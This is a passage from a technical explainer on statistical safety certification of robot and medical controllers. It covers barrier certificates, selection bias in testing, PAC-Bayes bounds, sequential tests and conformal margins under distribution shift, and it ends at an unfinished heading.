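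If the estimate of L is too low, the condition can fail at many states even though every sample passes. Suppose the true L is 2, but the engineers estimate 1 and keep the samples at τ = 0.05. They then require a margin of only 0.05, and the condition can fail at any state more than 0.025 from its nearest sample. That is half of all states in one dimension and 99.8% in nine. Testing a few dozen new random states would reveal a failure that widespread, so a random test is a quick check on the proof. It is much less likely to find a failure confined to a few steep places.

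### Leaving a small set uncovered

A scenario program can do without L if the engineers accept that some states may violate the condition. Samari and colleagues give a sufficient sample size of

(2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + v + 1),

where v is the number of coefficients in the certificate. A quadratic function of nine variables has 55, so with ε = 1% and δ = 5% about 11,800 random states are enough, compared with a billion for the grid. The number of state variables matters only through the number of coefficients.

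As with the three-car certificates, this 1% is a share of volume, not of runs. In nine dimensions, a layer only 0.0006 thick around the surface of a unit cube takes up 1% of its volume. If the condition fails in that layer, it fails where it is needed to keep the system from leaving, so every run that approaches the edge is at risk.

### Sampling disturbances instead of states

In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sample disturbances, such as gusts of wind, rather than states. They assume that the system's equations are known but the distribution of disturbances is not. For each sampled disturbance, they require h to keep at least 99% of its value in the next step. They use polynomial algebra to check this condition for all states at once, so the remaining risk comes from disturbances not in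 the sample.

These guarantees come in two strengths. A state-pointwise guarantee applies to one state chosen before the data are drawn, and gives confidence 1 − δ that the risk of leaving the certified region in the next step is at most ε. A state-uniform guarantee gives confidence 1 − δ that this bound holds for all certified states together. The pointwise guarantee is weaker because different data sets can be misleading about different states. With δ = 1%, a different 1% of data sets could be misleading about each of 100 states, so that every data set would be misleading about one of them. The system might move into that state, so a pointwise guarantee can't simply be extended from one step to several.

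Wu and colleagues obtain the pointwise guarantee from the VC dimension V, which measures how many different ways a family of functions can divide up a set of data. It requires

(5/ε) × (ln(4/δ) + V ln(40/ε))

disturbance samples. Their scenario method gives the stronger, uniform guarantee with

(2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m)

samples, where m is the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, and V is at most 15 too. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, the VC formula then gives about 66,000 samples and the scenario formula 4,382. The VC bound has to hold for every function in the family, while the scenario bound concerns only the one that the optimisation selects. In return, the scenario method requires h to be linear in its coefficients, which excludes most neural networks.

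With the uniform guarantee, the system stays in the certified region for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. At ε = 1%, this bound falls to 0.2% after 600 steps, or one minute at ten decisions per second. The confidence stays at 99.9% because every step relies on the same data. Keeping the total risk over 600 steps to 1% would take about 2.6 million samples. Each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation, and going from 877 samples to 4,382 raised its running time from 25 to 453 seconds.

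Accepting some risk enlarged the certified region in the same example. A method that guards against every possible disturbance certified at most 45% of the safe set, while the scenario method certified 65% at ε = 1%. In a jet-engine example, however, the scenario method certified nothing even at ε = 99%. Wu and colleagues then required the barrier condition to hold only on average over disturbances. This worked, but the guarantee was pointwise and covered only a single step. To make such guarantees uniform, they plan to cover the state space with samples and use a Lipschitz constant, which would bring back the drawbacks described above.

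Wu and colleagues also say that a step in the work of Salamati and colleagues needs further justification. Salamati and colleagues estimate the average next value of B from repeated observations at each state. The inequality they use for this estimate applies to a function fixed in advance, but the program chooses B after seeing the data.

### Checking every state of a model

Formal verification checks whole regions of states instead of samples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space of a known model into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each triangle, a program calculates upper and lower limits on the network's values, its slopes and the model's motion. If the worst combination of these satisfies the barrier condition, the condition is proved for every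 state in the triangle. If the best combination violates it, the certificate is wrong. Otherwise the program splits the triangle in two and tries again. The proof needs no sampling margin because the limits account for every state in the triangle.

For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 seconds, while an older solver took 635 seconds. A network with 512 neurons took 145 seconds, and the older solver ran out of time. The hardest problem needed 36 minutes and three million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons. Vertovec and colleagues name the size of the network and the number of state variables as the two main bottlenecks. For networks made of linear pieces, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) found that listing the pieces took most of the computing time. These figures are only for the certificate,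 which proves that a safe action exists in every certified state. The robot's controller still has to choose one.

The proof also depends on the accuracy of the model. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for verifying neural certificates assume full knowledge of the system. The warehouse robot's certificate assumed that the robot can slow down by 1 m/s every second, so at a speed of 1 m/s it may start braking as late as 1 m from the person. If a dusty floor reduces its braking to 0.8 m/s every second, it needs 0.625 m to stop and stops 0.375 m from the person, inside the 0.5 m limit. Engineers can add a margin for model error to the barrier condition, but they need to know how large that error can be.

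## Can the same data choose a controller and certify it?

Suppose a vendor trains 20 versions of the warehouse robot's controller and gives each one 59 test runs. Completing all 59 without a failure certifies a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Suppose also that every version truly fails in 5% of runs. Each then has a 0.95^59 = 4.85% chance of a clean record, as the test intends, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is

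1 − (1 − 0.0485)^20 = 63%.

The vendor will offer that version to the buyer with a wrong certificate. The 5% risk of error applied to a controller chosen before the test, but the vendor chose this one afterwards because of a lucky test result.

Tuning has the same effect. If an engineer responds to each failed test by changing the margin and running 59 new tests, and none of the changes brings the failure rate below 5%, the chance of passing within five attempts is up to 22%. Stopping when the results look good also has this effect. If an engineer recalculates the exact bound after every run and stops at the first pass, a robot that fails 5% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing within 181 runs, and that chance keeps growing with more runs.

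Engineers can use the same data to choose a controller and certify it, but only if the certification calculation accounts for the data's role in the choice. Otherwise they need new data to certify it.

### New runs for the winner

The simplest remedy is to choose a controller by any method, freeze it, and test it once on new runs. In the example this takes 59 extra runs, for a total of 1,239. Certifying all 20 versions at once with the Bonferroni correction would take 117 clean runs each, or 2,340. A certificate from new runs is also valid when nobody can describe how the engineers chose the controller, which is common after months of tinkering.

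The held-out data lose this property once they influence a decision. If the winner fails and the engineers test the runner-up, this second attempt has its own chance of passing by luck. They can plan for this by allowing a 2.5% risk of a lucky pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous risk on each later one. The total risk then never exceeds 5%, however many attempts they make. The first three attempts need 72, 86 and 99 clean runs, with new runs for each attempt.

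### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed making the held-out test part of the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that is positive when behaviour is undesirable, and the algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

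where θ stands for the weights of the controller it returns. For the warehouse robot, g could be the failure rate minus 1%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the scheme to language models, lays out the usual steps:

1. Split the data into a selection set and a safety set.
2. Use the selection set to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
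3. Use the safety set to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

In step 2, the algorithm predicts the result of the safety test using an inflated margin, often twice as wide as the one the test will use. A candidate that barely passes on the selection set has probably been lucky there. With 1,000 safety runs and a 1% limit, the test allows four failures. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.4% passes about 63% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% passes about 95% of the time. The inflated margin makes the search favor controllers with the lower rate. It doesn't affect validity, which depends only on step 3, so engineers can adjust it freely before they open the safety set.

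The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe controller, not the share of returned controllers that are unsafe. If every candidate the algorithm could return is unsafe, it should return "No Solution Found" at least 95% of the time at δ = 5%, but any controller it does return is unsafe. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier account of the framework, also gives each constraint its own δ, so the risks of several constraints can add up.

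The researchers tried the method on grade predictions for 43,000 students in Brazil and on an insulin pump controller. UMass Amherst reports that the method avoided several kinds of gender bias in the grade predictions. According to Stanford News (2019), the group was not ready to try the insulin algorithm on real people.

### Testing a list of margins

Engineers usually want the smallest margin that is safe enough, so a single yes-or-no test wastes information. Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is above ε for each margin setting. Engineers may use a setting only if the data refute its hypothesis. The method limits the chance of refuting even one true hypothesis, so engineers can choose any setting that passes.

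The Bonferroni correction would achieve this, but testing the settings in a fixed order often works better. Suppose the engineers decide in advance to test clearances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 m, in that order, with 1,000 runs each, and to stop at the first one they can't certify to the 1% limit. Each test uses the full δ of 5%, which allows up to four failures. If the robot fails 0, 2, 4 and 9 times, the first three settings pass and the engineers can choose 0.7 m. The Bonferroni correction would give each test a δ of 1.25%, which allows only three failures, so the smallest certified clearance would be 0.8 m.

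Each test can use the full δ because an unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe setting in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If that setting fails, testing stops before any later setting can pass.

The order in which settings are tested must not depend on the test data. The guarantee still holds if the order is poor, but the procedure may not certify any setting. For example, if the engineers also count undelivered pallets as failures, a clearance of 0.9 m may block the aisles and fail the first test, ending the sequence before it reaches a setting that works.

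### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes methods use all the data for both jobs. The engineers first fix a probability distribution over controllers, called the prior and written P₀. Then they look at the data and choose a new distribution P, called the posterior. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, brought the bound to robots with cameras and depth sensors. With confidence 1 − δ over n training environments,

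C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

- C(P) is the expected loss in a new environment, for a controller drawn at random from P. If a collision counts as 1 and a clean run as 0, it is the failure rate.
- Ĉ(P) is the average loss of such controllers in the n training environments.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution. It is zero if P = P₀.

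The bound holds for every posterior P at once, so the engineers may search for the one that minimises the right-hand side. The prior can be a bad guess, but they must choose it independently of the data, as *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses.

If the prior gives equal weight to 20 controllers, moving all the weight to one of them gives a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3. The Bonferroni correction adds the same amount, because dividing δ by 20 increases ln(1/δ) by ln 20. A prior that favors the controllers the engineers expected to do well makes this term smaller for those controllers and larger for the others.

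The KL divergence can be very large for a neural network. If the prior and posterior are bell curves of equal width around each weight, moving 10,000 weights by one prior standard deviation each gives a KL of 5,000. With 2,000 environments, the second term is above 1 and the bound is vacuous. Moving each weight by a tenth of a standard deviation instead gives a KL of 50 and a second term of 12 percentage points at 95% confidence.

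The square-root bound is also loose when failures are rare, like Hoeffding's inequality. Majumdar and colleagues therefore calculate their final figures from a sharper version, which bounds the divergence between the observed and true failure rates. If one of the 20 controllers has no failures in 1,000 environments, the square-root formula gives an upper limit of 7.1% on its true failure rate at 95% confidence, and the sharper version gives 1.0%.

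### How tight the bound was on robots

In their first experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that steers between cylinders using 20 distance readings. They chose a distribution over 50 simple steering rules, starting from equal weights, and estimated the true collision rate in another 100,000 environments. The bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
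|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Using half of the 1,000 environments to choose a rule and the other half for an exact binomial test would also give a bound of about 12% for a rule with that collision rate. So for a short list of simple rules, PAC-Bayes and a held-out test give about the same bound.

A neural network that tells a robot arm where to grasp fared worse. After training on 2,000 objects, its guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, but it succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. An exact bound computed from those 1,000 objects alone would guarantee a success rate of about 79%. The penalty seemed to help training, since the same network trained without it succeeded on 78.0%.

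Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone around obstacles. Training in 1,000 simulated environments guaranteed success in 88.6% of new ones, and 18 of 20 real flights succeeded. Twenty flights are too few to check the guarantee, since 18 successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72% at 95% confidence.

In all these results, the certificate covers a random draw from P, not a single network that the operator draws and keeps. The same limitation applies to the policy mixtures from constrained training. Herceg and Antunes (2026) also write in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* that most such work assumes bounded losses and identical training and deployment conditions.

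The bound is harder to apply in reinforcement learning because the steps within a run depend on one another. Earlier bounds for this case grew with the fourth power of the effective run length 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 100 million when the discount γ is 0.99. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that grows only with the first power, a factor of 100. The penalty in this bound also contains the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the system's state barely depends on where it started.

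On four simulated walking and running tasks, Zitouni and colleagues' bounds on expected reward became informative and tightened during training. However, engineers must estimate the mixing time from data, and too low an estimate makes the certificate overconfident, so Zitouni and colleagues keep the largest estimate so far. Their prior also follows the controller during training, which is valid only if the runs used to compute each bound are collected after the prior is set.

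### Stopping early without cheating

A sequential test lets engineers look at the results after every run. In a test for the warehouse robot, based on a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, they start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.99/0.95 after each safe run and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and certify the robot as soon as the score reaches 20.

If the robot's true failure rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and if the rate is higher, the expected multiplier is below 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game, and the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20. This limit holds no matter when the engineers choose to stop.

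This freedom can require more runs. A robot with no failures passes after 73 runs, compared with 59 in the fixed test, and one with a single failure passes after 113, compared with 93. But a robot with a true failure rate of 1% passes after about 120 runs on average, while a fixed test that gives it a 90% chance of passing needs 153.

Robotics researchers have developed sequential tests mostly for comparing policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that evaluators can often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting. In their method, STEP, the evaluator fixes δ and a maximum number of trials, then after each pair of trials either declares one policy better or continues. STEP calculates the stopping regions in advance, making them as large as possible while keeping the error within δ for every pair of success rates that would make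 the declaration false.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods, with the largest reduction in close comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* reports needing 25–35% fewer simulation runs than the 2,000 planned for fixed batches.

Comparing many policies brings the selection problem back. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, and the Bonferroni correction would leave each pair an error allowance of 0.026%. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead reassigns the allowance of each settled comparison to those still open, and directs new trials to the policies in open comparisons. This took up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods. Simulator results can set the initial allowances, and a misleading simulator only slows the ranking.

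The best of 20 controllers may still fail in 8% of runs, so ranking first doesn't show that a controller is safe. The trials used to rank the controllers also can't serve as an ordinary test of the winner's failure rate, because such a test assumes the controller was chosen without using those trials.

### Reusing every recorded failure

Holding out data is especially difficult when the useful examples are failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built a warning system for a quadcopter from as few as 25 failures. A person watches recorded or simulated flights and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The system stores the states at which the person intervened and raises an alarm when a new flight comes within a distance r of any stored state.

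The researchers measure the distance from each stored state to the nearest other stored state, then set r to the distance at the usual conformal rank. With 25 states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, r is the 21st smallest of these distances.

The stored states both define the alarm region and calibrate it, which would normally be invalid. If each state counted as its own neighbour, every distance would be zero, and so would r. Measuring each state's distance only to the others treats it like a new failure being compared with the stored ones.

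One asymmetry remains, because the old distances ignore the new state. Including it could only shorten them, since adding a neighbour doesn't move the others. The researchers' r is therefore at least as large as the r from a fully symmetric calculation. That calculation treats all 26 states alike, so the ranking argument applies and the miss rate is at most 20%, on average over sets of stored failures.

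With all 25 states available for calibration, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. To calibrate standard classifiers for comparison, Feldman and colleagues had to hold out 10 failures, which raises the minimum to 1/11, or 9.1%. A random forest calibrated this way still raised about as few false alarms as their method, so the method's practical advantage was mainly the lower miss rate it can guarantee.

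The reuse is valid only if the method treats stored and new failures the same way. In a second test, the quadcopter flew through a gate using camera images, which the researchers compressed into 400 numbers before measuring distances. They fitted the compression to safe flights only, because fitting it to the stored failures might have placed those closer together than new ones. The guarantee covers only missed alarms, so a system that always sounds the alarm would satisfy it.

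### Certifying for new warehouses

The certificate that Schnitzer and colleagues published in February 2026 starts from a finished policy and a fresh sample of tasks, which here are warehouses. It handles its two layers of sampling, tasks and runs per task, in turn:

1. For each of n sampled tasks, calculate a lower bound on the policy's success rate from its runs there. Each bound has a small chance β of being wrong.
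2. Count the tasks whose lower bound falls below the required level B. From this count, calculate a limit ε on the share of new tasks where the policy falls short of B, allowing for a few wrong bounds in the first step.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs in each of 250 warehouses, the requirement is a 98% success rate, and β is 0.01%. A warehouse counts as meeting the requirement if the robot fails there at most five times. If all 250 do, the formula gives ε = 5.9% at 99% confidence. If the engineers knew each warehouse's success rate exactly and all 250 met the requirement, ε would be 1.8%.

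Most of the difference comes from letting the engineers decide, after seeing the data, how many wrong bounds to allow for. The formula divides δ by n + 1 to cover every possible decision. It makes no such correction for the level B, so the operator has to fix B in advance, as with the cut-off on a learned safety score.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the certified success rates with rates estimated from 10 million runs per environment. The certified rates were below the estimates and closest to them where safety was high.

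Their guarantee concerns the long-run success rate in a new warehouse. An operator who instead wants to bound the risk of the next run, in a warehouse not yet seen, can use an ordinary binomial test, but with only one run from each sampled warehouse, which leaves 250 of the 250,000 runs.

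## Does a margin still protect when deployment differs from testing?

Suppose the operator tests the warehouse robot in one building and then deploys it in another, with a dustier floor, new racks and different workers. Its errors there follow a different distribution, so the ranking argument behind its margin no longer applies. The margin can still protect people if engineers make it large enough to cover the change. To work out how large, they need a way to measure the change and an upper limit on its size, called the shift radius ρ.

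The choice of measure can decide whether a usable margin exists at all. Take the exponential prediction errors from before, which average 8 cm. If engineers knew this distribution exactly, a margin of 0.24 m would keep the chance of a larger error to 5%. Here are two ways the new building might change the errors:

| Change | Total variation | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|
| Every error grows by 3 cm | 31% | 3 cm |
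| New racks hide people, and 3% of errors become 4 m | 3% | about 3.7 m |

Total variation is the smallest share of runs one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. When every error grows, total variation is only 31%, because most of the larger errors have sizes that were already common. The largest movement is the most that any error has to change.

Adding 3 cm to the margin, for a total of 0.27 m, covers the uniform growth. A margin of 0.31 m is enough for the hidden people, by the total variation rule below. If the measures are swapped, no finite margin covers the uniform growth, and the hidden people require a margin of almost 4 m.

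### Total variation moves the percentile

If the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is at most ρ, the probability of any event differs between them by at most ρ. So if errors exceed a margin in 2% of test runs, they exceed it in at most 2% + ρ of deployed runs. To keep that share within ε, engineers set the margin at the (1 − ε + ρ) quantile of the test errors. For ε = 5%, a shift of ρ = 3% moves the margin from the 95th percentile to the 98th.

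| Assumed ρ | Percentile | Margin if the errors are known | Fewest calibration runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95th | 0.24 m | 59 |
| 3% | 98th | 0.31 m | 149 |
| 4% | 99th | 0.37 m | 299 |
| 4.9% | 99.9th | 0.55 m | 2,995 |
| 5% | 100th | none | none |

At ρ = 5%, the replaced runs alone can account for all of the tolerated risk, and their errors could be any size. The aisles described earlier allow a margin of at most 0.40 m, which covers a shift of up to about 4.3%. With a larger margin, a single person in the aisle would block the robot.

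If the total variation distance between testing and deployment is at most ρ, a certified failure rate of 1% becomes 1% + ρ. In the CORE-RL tests, noise raised one robot's failure rate from 2.9% to 68%, so the distance was at least 65%, far more than a margin of this kind could cover.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. Random noise was added to a recorded flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The method set the margin at about the 94th percentile to meet a target of 80% under a shift of up to 14.2%. Over 50 repetitions, this margin reached the target and the unadjusted one fell short. Two more cautious methods in the same study reached 80% without adjusting for the shift, because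 their margins were already larger than necessary.

### When some situations become more common

Total variation allows the replaced runs to be arbitrarily bad. The new building often has the same situations as the old one in different proportions, and a smaller margin is then enough.

An f-divergence measures such changes using the likelihood ratio z, which is how many times as common a situation is in deployment as in testing. The divergence is the average of f(z) over the tested distribution. The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Setting f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation, and f(z) = z ln z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which PAC-Bayes bounds use.

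Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, showed how to get a conformal margin from any f-divergence. Apart from a small correction for the number of runs, the calculation has two steps:

1. For each share β of test runs that a margin might cover, find the lowest share it could cover in any deployment within ρ.
2. Use the smallest β for which that lowest share is still at least 1 − ε.

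Suppose crowded aisles account for 50% of test runs and 60% of deployed runs, and nothing else changes. The total variation is 10%, which exceeds ε = 5%, so the total variation rule gives no finite margin. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.02, which gives a margin at the 98.2nd percentile, or 0.32 m. If the engineers know the proportions themselves, they can reduce the margin to 0.25 m. No situation is more than 1.2 times as common in deployment as in testing, so a margin that 4.2% of test runs exceed is enough.

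*Not all distributional shifts are equal* makes a related criticism of Cauchois and colleagues.

The 2024 paper points out that Cauchois and colleagues set a single limit on two kinds of change: changes in the inputs, such as more crowded aisles, and changes in what follows from a given input, such as people walking differently in the same aisle. Treating the two separately gives smaller margins.

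The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a percentile below 100 for any finite ρ, because making a very rare situation common requires a very large ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in testing. But the divergence is infinite if deployment includes a situation that could never have occurred in testing, so limiting it assumes that the new building presents no such situation.

### Wasserstein distance and the controller's sensitivity

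Wasserstein distances measure how far outcomes move between testing and deployment. If we pair each test run with a deployed run so that the pairs are as similar as possible, the 1-Wasserstein distance is the average difference within pairs. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest difference, listed as "largest movement" in the table above.

If a controller's loss changes by at most L per unit change in its conditions, and the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of test and deployment conditions is at most ρ, then its expected loss rises by at most L·ρ in deployment. For example, if sensor readings are off by 2 cm more on average in deployment, and each centimetre of error brings the robot up to 3 cm closer to people, its average clearance shrinks by at most 6 cm.

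This allowance works for costs that change gradually. A collision count jumps from 0 to 1 with an arbitrarily small change in position, so it has no finite L. The formula therefore doesn't directly apply to a failure rate.

Herceg and Antunes added the allowance to the PAC-Bayes bound in April 2026. Their version also accepts costs with no upper limit. With confidence 1 − δ over n training runs,

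C_ρ(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + ρ·L(P) + √[2σ²(P) (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)].

C_ρ(P) is the highest expected cost in any deployment within ρ, L(P) is the average sensitivity of the controllers in P, and σ²(P) reflects how much their costs vary between runs. The other symbols mean the same as in the original bound.

Two controllers can face the same shift and need different allowances, because one amplifies disturbances more than the other. Herceg and Antunes therefore use a penalty for the shift that depends on the controller. Their search for P minimises the whole right-hand side of the bound, including this penalty, so it favours controllers that react less to disturbances. They contrast this with an earlier extension of PAC-Bayes control, based on f-divergences, whose penalty was the same for every controller and so couldn't help an engineer choose between them.

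They calculate L for linear systems with a known model. In these systems, a single matrix converts the disturbances during a run into weighted positions, speeds and commands, and L is the largest factor by which this matrix can amplify a disturbance. The matrix also determines σ, so reducing the amplification shrinks two terms of the bound. L is much harder to calculate for a neural controller, as it was for barrier certificates.

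Their numerical example is a simple system in which commands change the speed and the speed changes the position. A run lasts ten steps, and its disturbances form a vector of 22 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. They set the radius ρ to 0.08 and shifted the average disturbance in the test data by an amount within it. This is a large shift, since a typical disturbance vector has a length of about 0.09.

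The ordinary bound failed for every size of training set because the actual test cost exceeded it. The robust bound held, and the controller trained with it also had a lower cost on the shifted data. More training runs shrank the last term of the bound but did not reduce ρ·L(P). Herceg and Antunes chose a shift inside the radius, so the example shows that the bound works when ρ is right, but not how to choose ρ.

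### Many small changes and a few large ones

A real move to a new building could combine both changes in the opening example, with errors growing by 3 cm everywhere and a rack hiding someone in 3% of runs. Total variation works badly for the small changes, as does the ∞-Wasserstein distance for the rare large ones.

The Lévy–Prokhorov measure has two limits. Every outcome may move by up to a distance w, and a share ρ of outcomes may also move by any amount. Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, turned it into a conformal margin, which apart from a small-sample correction is

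(1 − ε + ρ) quantile of the test errors + w.

For the warehouse, this is the 98th percentile plus 3 cm, or 0.34 m. Setting w to zero gives the total variation margin, and setting ρ to zero gives the ∞-Wasserstein margin.

A limit on the 1-Wasserstein distance also fits this form. If errors move by 1 cm on average, at most 2% of them can move by more than 50 cm, so w = 50 cm and ρ = 2% is a valid pair. The pair w = 25 cm and ρ = 4% is also valid, and engineers can use whichever pair gives the smaller margin.

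The formula by Aolaritei and colleagues gives a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised the percentile further with Hoeffding's correction, so that the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ for the calibration set in use.

### From straight roads to turning cars

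Long and colleagues tested these margins on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. A simple formula uses two seconds of a vehicle's movement to predict its position six seconds later, assuming constant speed and heading. Across 49,787 recordings, the distance between the predicted and actual positions (the error) had a median of 9.4 m and a 90th percentile of 23.8 m.

The margin was first calibrated on Boston and tested on Singapore. The 90th percentile of prediction error barely changed, from 23.9 m to 23.7 m. A new city changes camera images a lot but hardly affects the error of a constant-speed prediction. Because the margin depends only on the distribution of errors, a large change in surroundings may not require a larger margin.

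Next they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning vehicles. The 90th percentile rose from 20.2 m to 29.7 m. They repeated the test 1,000 times, with 1,000 calibration vehicles each time, aiming to cover 90% of turning vehicles with 90% confidence.

| Margin | Assumed shift | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, no allowance | none | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
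| Conformal, ∞-Wasserstein | 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| Robust optimisation, ∞-Wasserstein | 8 m | 92.3% | 99.1% | 31.5 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, average guarantee | 5 m and 5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, with confidence | 5 m and 5% | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |
| Robust optimisation, Lévy–Prokhorov | 5 m and 5% | 94.1% | 99.9% | 33.1 m |

(The robust optimisation rows cover sampling error with an added distance instead of a higher percentile.)

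Without an allowance, one turning vehicle in three fell outside the predicted circle. The allowances restored coverage by widening the circle's radius from about 20 m to between 30 and 37 m. Most of that increase was unavoidable, because no circle with a radius below 29.7 m covers 90% of turning vehicles with this predictor. A car could hardly drive in a city if it had to keep out of a 60 m wide circle around every turning vehicle, so a predictor that anticipates turns would help more than any choice of measure.

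The assumed shift of 8 m was also too small, because the 90th percentiles differ by 9.5 m and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is at least as large as the gap at any percentile. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the two rows that assume 8 m. The conformal margin in those rows reached its target because Hoeffding's correction had added nearly 3 m. With the tighter exact correction, the radius would probably have been about 29 m, slightly less than needed.

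A fixed allowance also stops working if conditions keep getting worse. In an image classification test, Long and colleagues added noise to photographs at five levels of severity. Without an allowance, coverage fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the worst. The Lévy–Prokhorov margin with confidence met its guarantee at the two mildest levels, but its coverage gradually fell below the guarantee as the noise became more severe.

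### From coverage to collisions

A vehicle outside its predicted circle doesn't always cause a crash. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) counted collisions in *When Environments Shift* using a simulated two-lane corridor where a car had to avoid two other vehicles. They created ten test environments by making the other vehicles slightly faster and changing where they were heading.

With margins from the original environment, a car that planned its whole route at the start often collided. A car that replanned at every step collided less, even where coverage had fallen, because it could correct for a bad prediction. Margins with an ∞-Wasserstein allowance kept coverage at the 90% target and nearly eliminated collisions in all ten environments.

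Rahaman and colleagues also reduced the shift that the allowance had to cover. They trained a generative model to produce calibration errors for the conditions the car currently observes, such as how fast other vehicles are moving sideways. Some collisions remained until the researchers combined these synthetic errors with the allowance.

### New patients

Controllers that meet a safety limit in training can also violate it when the system they control changes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied this with simulated diabetes patients. The controllers recommend insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb it, and the controllers can't observe these differences directly.

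Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe-learning algorithms, each on a single patient per group, and tested them on new patients. The targets were blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none met either on the new patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for those seven, for example from 87.3% to 76.7% for the algorithm CPO. The eighth, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time on both the training and the new patients.

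The test episodes lasted seven simulated days and the training episodes lasted one, so the longer runs may explain part of the drop. Training on one patient also makes the test severe, because it gives no information about how patients vary.

The researchers then added a filter, or shield, with a physical margin. It forecasts glucose after each candidate action and penalises the action if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α, an action that passes the filter keeps glucose from falling below 70 over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α.

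This approach handles the shift in the forecast, which is easier than handling it in the controller. The forecasting network adjusts to each new patient using recent readings, while the controller stays the same. In type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points to 95.1%. In type 2 patients without pumps, it raised the time in range of another algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, by only 4.5 points and made glucose levels less steady. Even with the shield, PCPO's time in range stayed below 46% in every group.

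The probability guarantee does not cover all of the shield's use in practice. The shield makes risky actions less likely but does not forbid them, and it switches off its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors in that range caused repeated overcorrection. Kwon and colleagues add that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and that a 10 mg/dL margin may then be too small.

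### Where does ρ come from?

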